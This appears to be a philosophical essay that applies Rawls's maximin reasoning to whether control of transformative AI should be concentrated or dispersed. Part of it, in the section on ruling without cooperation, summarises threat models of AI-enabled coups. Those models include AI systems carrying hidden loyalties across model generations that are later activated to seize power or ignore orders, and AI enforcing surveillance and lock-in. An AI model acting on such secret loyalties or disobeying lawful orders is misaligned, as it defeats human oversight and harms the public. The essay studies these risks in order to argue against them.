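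The equal-probability assumption cannot supply the probability of a bad ruler either. Each person has a claim to equal weight, but descriptions such as "good ruler" and "bad ruler" do not, and the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If rulers are either good or bad, the assumption makes a bad one 50 per cent likely, but adding a third category for negligent rulers lowers that to about 33 per cent.

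How good the evidence must be depends on what the parties would use it to decide. In the example, average wealth is about 15 under a bad ruler, 110 under a good one and 40 under dispersed control. Concentrated control therefore has higher expected wealth than dispersed control unless the probability of a bad ruler is above about 74 per cent. A rough estimate would be good enough if everyone agreed that the probability lay between 5 and 20 per cent. If reasonable estimates run from 50 to 90 per cent, the evidence does not settle the choice.

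Many of the past rulers whom hardly anyone could check treated their subjects terribly, but it is hard to say which of them resemble a person in sole control of transformative AI. They needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose AI did that work would have less to fear from refusal, which suggests that history understates the danger. But a ruler with almost unlimited wealth might also have less reason to take from others. The recent conduct of AI companies is weak evidence too, because when OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed one, they still had rivals, customers and governments to consider.

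Forecasts suffer from the same lack of comparable cases. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) argues for stating numerical probabilities partly because forecasters can then try to make their numbers accurate, and others can combine several people's estimates. Forecasters improve by comparing many predictions with what happened. Nobody has yet ruled with transformative AI, so they have no results to learn from, and by the time the first one arrived it might be too late to use it. The parties' knowledge does seem very insecure, but they can still be fairly confident that the probability of a bad ruler is not negligible.

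### Choosing without probabilities

Even if the parties should ignore such poor evidence, it does not follow that they should use the maximin rule. Peres lists four rules for choosing without known probabilities. One is the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced into decision theory. Laplace's rule treats the possibilities as equally likely. A rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz scores each option by a weighted mix of its best and worst outcomes. A rule from the statistician Leonard Savage minimises regret, which is the gap between what a person gets and what the best option would have given them in the same circumstances. The table applies all four rules to wealth in the example.

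| Rule | Concentrated control | Dispersed control | Unrestricted access | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: highest worst outcome | 5 | 40 | 0 | Dispersed control |
| Laplace: highest average, with good and bad turns equally likely | 62 | 40 | 30 | Concentrated control |
| Hurwicz: highest mix, with 1% weight on the best outcome and 99% on the worst | 105 | 40 | 0.6 | Concentrated control |
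| Savage: smallest maximum regret | 55 | 9,960 | 10,000 | Concentrated control |

Only the maximin rule selects dispersed control. The other three rules select concentrated control largely because the figures measure only wealth. On that measure, the ruler's 10,000 is 250 times as good as a secure life with 40, and liberty has no value.

Suppose instead that the utilities are 0 for a catastrophe or for life under a bad ruler, 10 for dispersed control, 10.5 for unrestricted access without a catastrophe, 11 for a good ruler's subjects and 12 for the ruler. All four rules then select dispersed control. The result changed because of how much the parties value the outcomes, which is the subject of Rawls's other two conditions, and not because they are ignorant of the probabilities.

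### Ambiguity aversion

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961. In a version that Peres quotes, urn A holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones, while urn B holds 100 red and white balls in an unknown proportion. People choose an urn and win $10 if they draw a red ball, and many choose A. When white is the winning colour, many choose A again. The first choice makes sense only if they think more than 49 per cent of the balls in B are white, and the second only if they think fewer than 49 per cent are. No single probability fits both choices, so these people are not maximising expected utility. They often still want urn A after noticing the inconsistency.

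Harsanyi's election bet cannot reveal this pattern, because it involves only one choice. A defender of Rawls can say that the parties, too, have no single probability. Suppose they think the chance of a bad ruler is between 50 and 90 per cent. At the midpoint, 70 per cent, concentrated control has an expected wealth of about 43, slightly more than the 40 under dispersed control. At 90 per cent, it has only about 24. Parties who dislike unknown odds, and so give most weight to the unfavourable end of the range, would choose dispersed control. If the range were 10 to 30 per cent, they would choose concentrated control, because its expected wealth would be at least 81.

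There is an argument that parties behind the veil ought to be averse to ambiguity. When people choose for others whose attitude to risk they do not know, they should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and ambiguity aversion is a form of caution about risk. A fair coin and a coin with either two heads or two tails both give you an even chance of heads as far as you know, but the trick coin's true chance is either 0 or 100 per cent. Disliking that wider spread of chances is like disliking a wider spread of winnings, and plenty of sensible people do. Since the parties do not know the attitudes of the people they are choosing for, they should dislike a wider spread of chances too.

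These premises imply a kind of egalitarianism in which the value of a benefit to one person depends partly on how well off others are. This differs from Harsanyi's average utilitarianism, which counts each person's utility separately. It also differs from Rawls's exclusive concern with the worst-off, because the parties still use whatever they know about probabilities. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports caution about concentrated control without requiring the parties to consider only the worst case.

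Some philosophers doubt that ambiguity aversion belongs in morality. In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2020) used a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment to challenge a theory by Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, who combine egalitarianism with choice under severe uncertainty. Experimental evidence also suggests that the aversion depends on the situation. Peres describes a study by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve in which people minded unknown odds less once they were sure that a random process, free of human interference, would decide the outcome. The parties could not have that assurance about a ruler, whose conduct is a matter of human choice. But dispersed control also has unknown odds, so ambiguity aversion favours it only if those odds are less uncertain or its failures less severe.

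### Real uncertainty about who will lead

People alive today are also unsure who will control transformative AI. The leading American companies are often only months apart. Large technological changes have also ruined secure careers and changed the ranking of nations before. The more change people expect from AI, the less they can count on keeping their present place, and the more reason they have to care how the average person will fare. To that extent, their situation resembles the original position.

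The resemblance is only partial, because people know a lot about themselves. Suppose that the head of one of five evenly matched companies has a 20 per cent chance of becoming the ruler in the example, while an ordinary citizen has none. Both think that any ruler is 75 per cent likely to rule badly. Under concentrated control, the citizen expects a wealth of about 29, which is less than the 40 that dispersed control offers, while the company head expects more than 2,000. They therefore prefer opposite arrangements despite having the same beliefs about rulers, whereas behind the veil they would reason alike.

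Real uncertainty about who will control transformative AI also shrinks over time. As one company pulls ahead, its head's chance of gaining control rises towards certainty. Rivals may agree to share control while each fears losing, but the eventual winner will have less and less reason to keep the agreement. Uncertainty in the original position does not shrink. Rawls excluded knowledge of one's place because it is unfair to use it, so the argument applies equally to someone who already knows they have won.

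### If the parties knew the probabilities

Suppose the first condition failed and the parties learned the exact probability of a bad ruler. A party who still followed the maximin rule would be open to Harsanyi's objection about the traveller who refuses to fly. Yet dispersed control might still be the better choice, because with the utilities given above it has higher expected utility than concentrated control whenever the probability of a bad ruler is above about 9 per cent. When the parties counted only wealth, the threshold was 74 per cent.

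If expected utility replaced maximin, the argument for dispersed control would depend on evidence about the ruler. A 95 per cent chance that the ruler would be good could then justify concentrated control, which it could not do under maximin. Supporters of dispersed control would have to dispute such estimates case by case, which is a weaker position than being able to set them aside.

Risk avoidance offers another way to defend attention to the worst case when the odds are known. It means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are precise. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguished it from ambiguity aversion and argued that it is the better foundation for Rawls's difference principle, because it picks out the ethical facts that people who accept the principle care about. Her point also applies to AI, since a subject who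 has lost every basic liberty has much the same complaint whether the parties were ignorant of the odds or knew them exactly. Risk avoidance can support giving the worst case more weight without considering it alone, so it need not rule out every gamble.

All of this depends on how good a life dispersed control guarantees. If that life had a utility of 2 instead of 10, perhaps because everyone was poor, expected utility would favour dispersed control only if the probability of a bad ruler exceeded about 82 per cent.

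## The second condition: whether there is little to gain above a guaranteed minimum

Rawls's second condition holds when the person choosing "cares very little, if anything" about gains above the guaranteed minimum. This minimum is what a person is sure to have, whatever their place, under the option that the maximin rule selects. In the example of 1,000 people, it is wealth of 40 with secure liberties. Under a good ruler, each subject has 100, and the ruler has 10,000 and power over everyone else. The condition fails if a party behind the veil would badly want the extra wealth or power.

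### The objection that people want more than a minimum

The philosophers Brian Barry and Allen Buchanan objected that a rational person may well want more than a satisfactory minimum. Rawls's own account seems to support this objection, since his parties want as many primary goods as they can get. Someone who finds 40 satisfactory can still prefer 100. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* makes the related complaint that Rawls's assumptions about the parties' psychology and ignorance already determine what they will choose, which leaves no problem for the maximin rule to solve.

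The condition compares possible gains with possible losses. Rawls thought it was not worth risking something important for a further advantage. The person with the $500 debt, for example, might lose their home by gambling.

Kaufman gave a different reply in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice* (2013), republished as a book chapter under the same title (2018). He argued that the minimum is a set of standards that institutions must meet, not a quantity of goods. If so, it is a mistake to ask how many dollars the minimum contains and why anyone would be content with that many. Institutions meet the standards when everyone has equal basic liberties, fair opportunities and enough resources to make use of them. People living under such institutions can still try to get rich.

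Rawls's wording fits this reading. He did not specify an amount, but wrote that his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum if they provide a workable theory of justice and meet reasonable demands of efficiency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added a principle, with priority over even the basic liberties, that requires a society to meet people's basic needs at least enough for them to understand and exercise their rights.

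Kaufman's reply works against someone who only wants more money, because a guaranteed minimum doesn't stop anyone from getting more. It is less effective against someone who would accept weaker liberties for a chance of great riches. To answer that person, Rawls needs the priority of liberty, or some other reason to think that riches add little to a life that already meets the standards. A very poor society also might not be able to afford the standards.

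### An income of $40,000 for everyone

AI might make a generous guaranteed minimum cheap to provide. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagined an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year. They argued that the case for a guaranteed income would then be stronger than it is today, when a similar policy would pay less, take a larger share of output and discourage more people from working.

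Paying everyone in a population of 7.6 billion $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion annually. For that to be 5 per cent of world output, output would have to be about $6,000 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to become roughly 50 to 75 times as large, which takes about six doublings.

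Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, so six doublings at that pace would take 210 years. But Bostrom and colleagues cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines matched human intelligence. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

Their calculation covers only the cash. They also imagined that the same 5 per cent would pay for advanced healthcare and entertainment, which would require either an even larger economy or very cheap services. Even so, the scenario shows that a society could give up much of its potential wealth and still provide a good minimum. If dispersed control halved the rate of growth, so that the economy doubled every two years instead of every year, everyone would reach $40,000 after 12 years instead of six.

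The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If paying everyone $40,000 takes 5 per cent of output, the economy produces $800,000 per person. That leaves $760,000 per person after the minimum is paid, and whoever controls the AI may decide who gets it. A party could reasonably object to settling for a twentieth of the average.

### Whether abundance makes further wealth matter less

How much the remaining $760,000 matters depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as a person gets richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed the economic benefits of AI against a risk of human extinction, starting from average American consumption of about $40,000 a year. In one version of his model, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is yearly consumption as a multiple of $40,000 and death has a value of 0. The table applies this formula to several levels of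 consumption.

| Yearly consumption | *c* | Value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.25 | 3 |
| $20,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| $40,000 | 1 | 6 |
| $80,000 | 2 | 6.5 |
| $800,000 | 20 | 6.95 |
| Unlimited | – | 7 |

Going from $10,000 to $40,000 adds 3 to the value of a year, while going from $40,000 to unlimited wealth adds only 1. Someone who is sure of $40,000 therefore has much less reason to gamble than a poor person does. Jones similarly observed that real people with low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

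However, a gain of 1 is not quite "very little, if anything". On this scale, a person with $40,000 would accept up to a 1 in 7 risk of immediate death in exchange for unlimited wealth, because a 6 in 7 chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. A party who thought life under a bad ruler was as bad as death should refuse any amount of money if the risk of a bad ruler were above 1 in 7, but should accept unlimited wealth if the risk were 1 in 100.

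The formula implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead, which many people who live on less would dispute. Its upper limit of 7 is an assumption, and Jones's results change greatly if value instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit.

Rawls considered a version of the worry about enormous gains while defending the difference principle. He returned to the choice between an option that yields 0 or *n* and one that yields 1/*n* or 1, and replied, much as he did to Arrow, that real societies do not face it. He argued that in a just society, higher incomes mostly cover the cost of training or reward people for work that benefits others, and that the growing supply of educated people keeps inequality down.

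That answer is weaker if AI does most of the work. Nobody then needs high pay as a reward for training, and a larger supply of educated people no longer holds down the incomes of those who own the machines. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that wages have always been more evenly spread than income from capital, and that AI could shift a large share of income from wages to capital. So *n* could become very large for the owners.

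But in Rawls's table the guaranteed amount shrinks towards nothing as *n* grows, whereas a minimum set at 5 per cent of output would rise with the economy. If output doubled again, everyone would be guaranteed $80,000. The average left over above the minimum would rise from $760,000 to $1.52 million per person, yet on Jones's scale the most that anyone could still gain would fall from 1 to 0.5. Abundance therefore makes the second condition easier to meet if the minimum grows with total wealth, at least for people whose wants have some limit.

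People sometimes want more than others have, and growth cannot satisfy that want for everyone. Rawls recognised that people who cared about their relative share might become preoccupied with wealth however rich they were. He expected this concern to be weak in a just society, because people's status would rest on equal citizenship instead of income. Under concentrated control of transformative AI, people would not have that equal status.

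### Power over one's own life

Bostrom and colleagues thought that power, like wealth, has quickly diminishing returns for a typical person. In their example, most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of no power.

A guarantee of power over one life and a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives both give a person power over one life on average. If power over each additional life were worth the same, people would be indifferent between the two options. Someone who prefers the guarantee values power over ten lives less than ten times as much as power over one. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that a good scheme would spread power widely enough to leave individuals a decent degree of control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights.

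The example does not quite isolate diminishing value, because the first life is the person's own. Someone might care a great deal about running their own life and not at all about running anyone else's. A cleaner test would first secure everyone's power over their own life, then offer a choice between certain power over one other person and a 10 per cent chance of power over ten others. Plenty of people would want neither. The second condition still holds for them on either interpretation, because they place little value on any power beyond that over their own lives.

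The same calculation applies to the society of 1,000. If a party is equally likely to be anyone, as Harsanyi assumed, concentrated control offers a 1 in 1,000 chance of power over all 1,000 lives and a 999 in 1,000 chance of no power. On average, the party gets power over one life, the same as if everyone ran their own. Concentrating power cannot raise this average, because one person can gain power over a life only if somebody else loses it, although a good ruler could raise average wealth by making the whole society richer. A party who cared only about power would choose concentrated control only if commanding 1,000 people were worth more than 1,000 times as much as running their own life.

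A few people seem to want power that much, and a party might be one of them. But under concentrated control, an ambitious person would almost certainly be a subject with no way to pursue that ambition. Dispersed control would at least leave them free to run for office or start a company.

Rawls wrote that people want some control over the rules that govern them, either directly or through representatives. If AI ran the hospitals, banks and police, a person with no say over it would have little power even over their own affairs. A satisfactory minimum of power would therefore have to include some share in decisions about AI. Most people might want little beyond that share for themselves, but someone who wants resources for a cause may always want more.

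### A person whose aims have no upper limit

Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist, and would spend any spare resources on that aim, would find a personal income of $40,000 almost irrelevant. A second fortune would do as much for the aim as the first. Bostrom and colleagues estimated that humanity could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars if no other civilisation has claimed them, with room for something like 10³⁵ human lives over the remaining lifetime of the universe.

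A comment on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* raises a related doubt about Jones's model, suggesting that extra wealth might not lose value for digital people who could rapidly copy themselves. The suggestion is brief, but if each copy had its own needs, there might be no level of wealth above which more wealth would matter little.

The second condition fails for such a person, but this alone does not give them a reason to want concentrated control. Suppose total resources are the same under either arrangement. Concentrated control gives them a 1 in 1,000 chance of directing everything, while dispersed control guarantees them a one-thousandth share. The value of their aim rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, so the two arrangements are equally good. They should prefer concentrated control only if it makes the total larger, or if the ruler is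 especially likely to share their aim.

The ruler might instead have no interest in the aim. Bostrom and colleagues described a planner who cares mostly about giving people the meat they want but also cares a little about animals. When the society is poor, the planner allows factory farming. When it is rich enough to afford the change easily, the planner ends factory farming, even though they care only slightly about animals. A planner with no concern for animals would never end it. If many people share control, some of them will probably care about a given cause and can spend part of their share on it. With one ruler, support for the cause depends on whether that ruler cares about it.

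If concentrated control produced far more wealth, though, this person would have a great deal to gain above the minimum. A defender of Rawls can still say that it would be wrong to risk everyone's liberties for an aim that many do not share. But that is a moral reason to refuse the gamble, and the person would still want what it might bring.

### A person who will die without AI

A longer life may also be worth far more than any minimum income. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers what building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would mean for people alive today, and compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The paper assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If they had it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death, people would live another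 1,400 years on average.

If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If successful AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be about 33 per cent. For someone with one year to live and a chance of 1,400 more, it would be over 99.9 per cent.

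Bostrom did not think people value every extra year equally. He observed that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Allowing for this in his models made longer delays worthwhile, but he still concluded that large risks are often worth taking. Jones also found that longer life is the main exception to caution. Jones (2025) reports in slides that even people for whom extra consumption quickly loses value would take a 25 per cent risk of extinction to halve death rates.

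These results have met strong opposition. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom wrote that he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and feared that AI might kill him before he reached 65, which illustrates that a person can care intensely about their own survival and still want AI to arrive later.

The second condition fails, however, for a patient with terminal cancer, because an income of $40,000 and secure liberties are not a satisfactory minimum without a cure. The patient wants a cure as soon as possible, and concentrated control helps them only if it produces one faster.

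Institutions that can check one another take time to agree, which might delay the benefits of AI. Bostrom put the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is a little under 1 per cent of the world's population. If the parties thought they were equally likely to be anyone alive when AI was about to arrive, each year of delay would lower their chance of living to benefit by a little under 1 percentage point. They would have good reason to accept a year's delay if the checks reduced the risk of catastrophe or tyranny by several percentage points.

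Bostrom's advice leaves room for such checks. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they can study the finished system. Someone must have the authority to impose that pause. Bostrom counted only people alive today, while Rawls's parties do not know which generation they belong to. They might be born long after the first cures and live under whatever arrangement the rapid development had produced.

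The patient would still not be safe once a cure existed. If the cure required regular treatment, a ruler who controlled the supply could stop providing it.

### An income that someone can withdraw

Suppose a ruler with sole control of AI offers everyone $400,000 a year, ten times the income Bostrom and colleagues imagined. If the ruler kept paying, everyone would be rich, and few would have much reason to complain about money. But the guaranteed minimum is what a person is sure to have. If the ruler can stop the payments at will, that minimum is whatever the person would have left without them, even if the ruler ends up paying for decades.

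Small risks of withdrawal add up over a lifetime. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the ruler, or a successor, ends the payments for good, a person has about a 45 per cent chance of still receiving them after 40 years (0.98⁴⁰). Longer lives make this worse. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that payments last for 1,400 years is about 25 per cent.

A supporter of concentrated control could reply that the ruler would have little reason to stop at the guaranteed minimum. Bostrom and colleagues argued that a state might become so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life, and that what matters most is that the state gives something. Even a rather selfish ruler might give that much. The low cost is a good reason to expect generosity, but a ruler would also consider other things.

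A ruler could also use the payments to demand obedience. People who depend on one person's goodwill for food, housing and medicine will hesitate to criticise that person, join a banned religion or help a political opponent. The ruler may never have to cut anyone off, because the possibility is enough to keep people quiet. They would then have their income but not the liberties that Rawls included in the minimum.

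An income can be secure even if the recipient does not control its source. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no votes, but courts can enforce its claim on the company's profits. Like a pensioner, the fund relies on institutions that can overrule whoever owes it money. That protection disappears if a ruler can ignore the courts, and AI could make this easier by freeing the ruler from the need for public support.

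Dispersed control would not make an income completely safe either, because a legislature can cut payments. But its members would have to answer to voters, many of whom would lose money from the cut. A constitution could offer further protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls came to regard a social minimum as a constitutional essential, which would mean that a society settles it before debating ordinary economic policy.

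Someone might therefore propose a compromise in which one person commands the AI but everyone else has a guaranteed income and inalienable rights. Rawls stopped resting the difference principle on the maximin rule because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains, some rival principles also protect basic liberties, opportunities and an adequate minimum, so people could accept any of their outcomes. Similarly, the maximin rule would give the parties little reason to reject the compromise if the ruler truly could not take away their income or rights.

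To guarantee a minimum under a ruler who controls transformative AI, somebody would have to be able to stop the ruler from taking it away, even if the ruler ordered the AI to help. Control over the AI would then no longer be fully concentrated. The ruler might still decide what the AI researched or produced, but could not use it against the people who enforced the guarantee.

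## The third condition: whether concentrated control risks outcomes no one could accept

Rawls's third condition concerns outcomes that a person could hardly accept. For the 999 subjects of a bad ruler, the loss of basic liberties matters more to this condition than low wealth. Rawls's examples of institutions that the parties would find intolerable were slavery, serfdom and other serious infractions of liberty.

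Someone who has 40 when they might have had 100 can still practise their religion, criticise the government and try to earn more, but someone who has 100 under a ruler who bans their religion cannot buy the right to practise it. Poverty alone would be unacceptable only if it prevented people from meeting their basic needs or using their liberties.

Rawls thought the third condition was met if utilitarianism might justify slavery, because the parties had an alternative that secured their liberties outright. Similarly, the condition does not require that a ruler with sole control of AI would probably be a tyrant. But the flight to Chicago in Harsanyi's example also meets the condition, since any plane can crash, so a bare possibility is a weak reason for caution. The argument about AI is stronger if one person's control could realistically end in tyranny.

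### Liberty of conscience

Rawls's clearest example of something the parties would refuse to risk is liberty of conscience, the freedom to hold and live by one's religious, philosophical and moral convictions. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1982) compared a principle that guarantees this liberty equally to everyone with one that lets the dominant religion restrict the others. The second would give members of the dominant religion more liberty and everyone else less, and the parties do not know which group they belong to. If they gambled on belonging to the dominant one, Rawls wrote, they would show that they "did not know what a religious, philosophical, or moral conviction was".

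Rawls's point is that people convinced that God requires them to pray do not think of prayer as one pleasure among many, which they might give up for a good enough chance of wealth. He presumed that when people do change their religion, they do so because something has persuaded them. He granted that this presumption is often false in practice, but thought that the parties should protect people's convictions anyway.

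Concentrated control makes the gamble worse because only the ruler's beliefs count. Majority rule gives a religion with many members some protection, but if 700 of the 1,000 people share a religion that a single ruler despises, all 700 are at risk. A party behind the veil does not know what the ruler will believe or what their own beliefs will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a nihilist would not want to end up in an intolerant religious society, so people with no convictions also have something to lose.

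Rawls admitted that this is not, strictly speaking, an argument, because it only draws attention to what convictions are like. He also said that discussion reaches an impasse with anyone who believes there is a rate of exchange between any two interests. Harsanyi's chooser believes this, since expected utility puts every outcome on a single scale. Real people sometimes take risks with their convictions, for example by accepting a well-paid job in a country that restricts their religion, but they can usually go home if they find the restrictions unbearable.

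### Finality

The parties' choice is final in the sense that they can never return to the original position and renegotiate. (Rawls also used "finality" for a different idea, that principles of justice override all other reasons for action.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is one of the main reasons the maximin rule suits their choice but not ordinary ones. People who can choose again have a chance to make up their losses.

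Suppose any ruler has a 10 per cent chance of ruling badly. If people choose a new ruler every four years, they can expect about four bad years out of 40, and the chance that more than half of their ten rulers will be bad is about 1 in 7,000. If they choose one ruler for 40 years, they can still expect four bad years on average, but they have a 1 in 10 chance of spending all 40 years under a bad ruler. Only the second arrangement carries a serious risk of ruining a person's whole life. The comparison assumes that a bad ruler cannot cancel the next election.

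Rawls also assumed that people enter their society by birth and leave it only by death. Those who reject its terms can comply resentfully, resist or start a civil war. In reality, the subjects of a tyrant have sometimes escaped abroad. If a ruler's AI controlled the whole world, they would have nowhere to go, and if that AI also ran an army, resistance would be hopeless.

### The strains of commitment

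The parties must also agree in good faith, so before accepting a principle, each has to consider whether they could keep to it in the worst position it allows. Rawls called the difficulty of keeping to such an agreement the strains of commitment. Grudging obedience is not enough, because the parties have to be able to endorse the terms willingly as members of society. A party who accepted concentrated control while planning to join a rebellion if the ruler turned out to be a tyrant would be making a promise they did not intend to keep.

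Waldron (2015) explained in *The strains of commitment* that this argument does not depend on the maximin rule. That is useful because he considered the case for the rule precarious and thought most commentators did too. Even if Harsanyi were right that the parties should use probabilities, and the chance of a tyrant were only 1 per cent, they would still be agreeing to terms they could not honour if the tyrant came to power.

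AI weakens one part of the argument. Rawls wanted principles that people would support willingly, partly because a society that relies on punishment needs a costly and dangerous system of enforcement. A ruler with obedient machines could keep order cheaply even if every subject hated the regime. But stability in Rawls's sense requires people to uphold their institutions because they think them just, so a regime could last without being stable. The moral objection to binding people to terms they could never endorse therefore remains, however little the ruler needs their endorsement.

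### Ruling without people's cooperation

Rawls assumed that people depend on one another. His circumstances of justice, the normal conditions under which cooperation is possible and necessary, include the fact that people's abilities are similar enough that no one can "dominate the rest". Anyone's plans can fail if enough others unite against them. His account largely follows that of David Hume, who thought that humans would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to creatures too weak to resist them. If AI could make one person that much stronger than everyone else, the parties would have good reason to prevent it while people were still roughly equal.

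*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several ways this could happen if AI that does research drove a century of technological progress in a decade. It might begin with a small lead. In ordinary exponential growth, an economy that is a year ahead of an equally fast-growing rival stays the same multiple of its rival's size. But if the growth rate keeps rising, the multiple grows too. In the paper's example, an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*². An economy one unit of time ahead is then larger than its rival by a factor of *e* raised to the power 2*t* + 1, which is about 20 when *t* = 1 and about 150 when *t* = 2. This is only a toy example, but it shows how a leader could pull away from a rival on the same growth path.

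Soldiers and officials can refuse to help someone seize a government, even someone who controls a large economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that automated armies and bureaucracies could remove this check by following orders with complete loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, identifies three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that could help them seize power. According to the report, leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, which could succeed even in an established democracy.

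In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described how secret loyalties might work. The head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty to the head into the next generation, which does the same to the one after. The company then sells its systems to the government and the armed forces. Later, the head activates the loyalty and takes over, or has the systems ignore certain orders. A head of state could do something similar openly by insisting on AI that obeys the leader personally instead of the law, and then cancelling an election.

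Surveillance could protect such a ruler afterwards. Secret police in the past needed many people to watch, listen and inform, whereas AI could search vast amounts of data for signs of dissent. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it might become good at detecting lies. A ruler could then arrest the organisers of a protest before it began. The same tools could help a lawful government find people planning a terrorist attack or a coup, so the danger depends largely on who controls them.

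Workers would also lose their bargaining power. Hadshar pointed out that nearly everyone has labour to sell, and that nobody can confiscate it. People can demand better treatment by withholding it, because factories, hospitals and armies stop working without them. If AI could do every economically valuable task, strikes would hurt only the strikers, and people would lose their main means of resisting a ruler at about the same time as they lost their livelihoods. Carvalho argued in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

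None of these writers treated this outcome as certain. Carvalho presented his account as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and Hadshar said that AI at its current level would not make her very worried about extreme concentration of power. The evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. Rulers' dependence on soldiers and officials is familiar from history, but hidden loyalties that pass from one generation of AI to the next are much more speculative. However, the argument does not need every step. Under concentrated control, the ruler would not need a coup because the arrangement already gives that person control of the AI. Loyal machines, surveillance and the loss of bargaining power would make it harder for the subjects to take that control back.

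### Lock-in

Past tyrannies have ended when the tyrant died, lost a war or lost the support of the army. Transformative AI could make each of these endings less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Human supporters change their minds and their children may disagree with them, but a copy would be as loyal as the original. The regime could then outlive its founder. If it governed the whole world, it would also have no foreign enemies to defeat it.

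A ruler might also try to change what the subjects want. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that advances in neuroscience and psychology could let people shape the preferences of others, including future generations. Subjects altered in this way might sincerely endorse their ruler, and so seem able to bear the strains of commitment. But Rawls required principles of justice to be public, so that people know the real basis of their society and do not accept it through manipulation. This would rule out an endorsement that the ruler had manufactured.

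Such a regime might never achieve perfect loyalty. The original model could have faults that every copy shared, or the ruler could lose control of it. This would give the parties little reassurance, because a malfunction might harm the subjects as much as the ruler. And if a regime lasted a thousand years, a party could well be born long after anyone could have prevented it.

### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

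Suppose the ruler in the example governs well for life. The 999 subjects have 100 each, they worship and speak as they please, and the ruler never overrules the courts. But the subjects cannot vote the ruler out, and the AI would defeat any rebellion. Hadshar imagined a similar society, in which elections continue but biased AI systems help choose the candidates, who compete by offering ever larger payments. People accept this because they are getting richer, while a handful of others decide everything that matters. She thought such a future would be much less good than one with proper representation, even if everyone was well off.

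Rawls's list of basic liberties includes equal political rights, so the kind ruler's subjects have already lost one. He acknowledged that liberal thinkers such as Benjamin Constant and Isaiah Berlin had valued political rights less than freedom of thought and conscience, and perhaps mainly as a way to protect those freedoms. He replied that political rights would still deserve priority if people needed them for that purpose. The subjects seem to be a counterexample because they have the other freedoms without any political rights, but they have them only for as long as the ruler chooses.

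The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a harder objection, which Pomona College's *Hart on Rawls on Liberty* summarises as a dispute about which worst outcome is best. In a society that gives up political liberties for wealth, the worst-off person longs to take part in politics and cares little for money. In a society that keeps those liberties, the worst-off person is poor and would gladly exchange them for a better standard of living. The maximin rule cannot determine which of these people is worse off, so the parties need some way of comparing the value of liberty and wealth. The poor person's complaint is fairly weak if dispersed control provides enough to live on well, but much stronger if it leaves people hungry.

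Whether the kind ruler's subjects are free depends on what freedom is. On one view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Berlin defended this view and accepted that an autocrat might leave people a good deal of personal freedom. So on this view, the subjects lose their freedom only if the ruler turns against them, although a high risk of that would give them reason to object in advance.

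On the rival view, people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived this idea in *Republicanism* (1997), called such a relationship domination. A slave is unfree even if the master never gives a harsh order, and by the same reasoning the kind ruler's subjects are unfree from the first day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with Rawls's concern for self-respect, which depends on people being able to regard one another as equals rather than as masters and subordinates.

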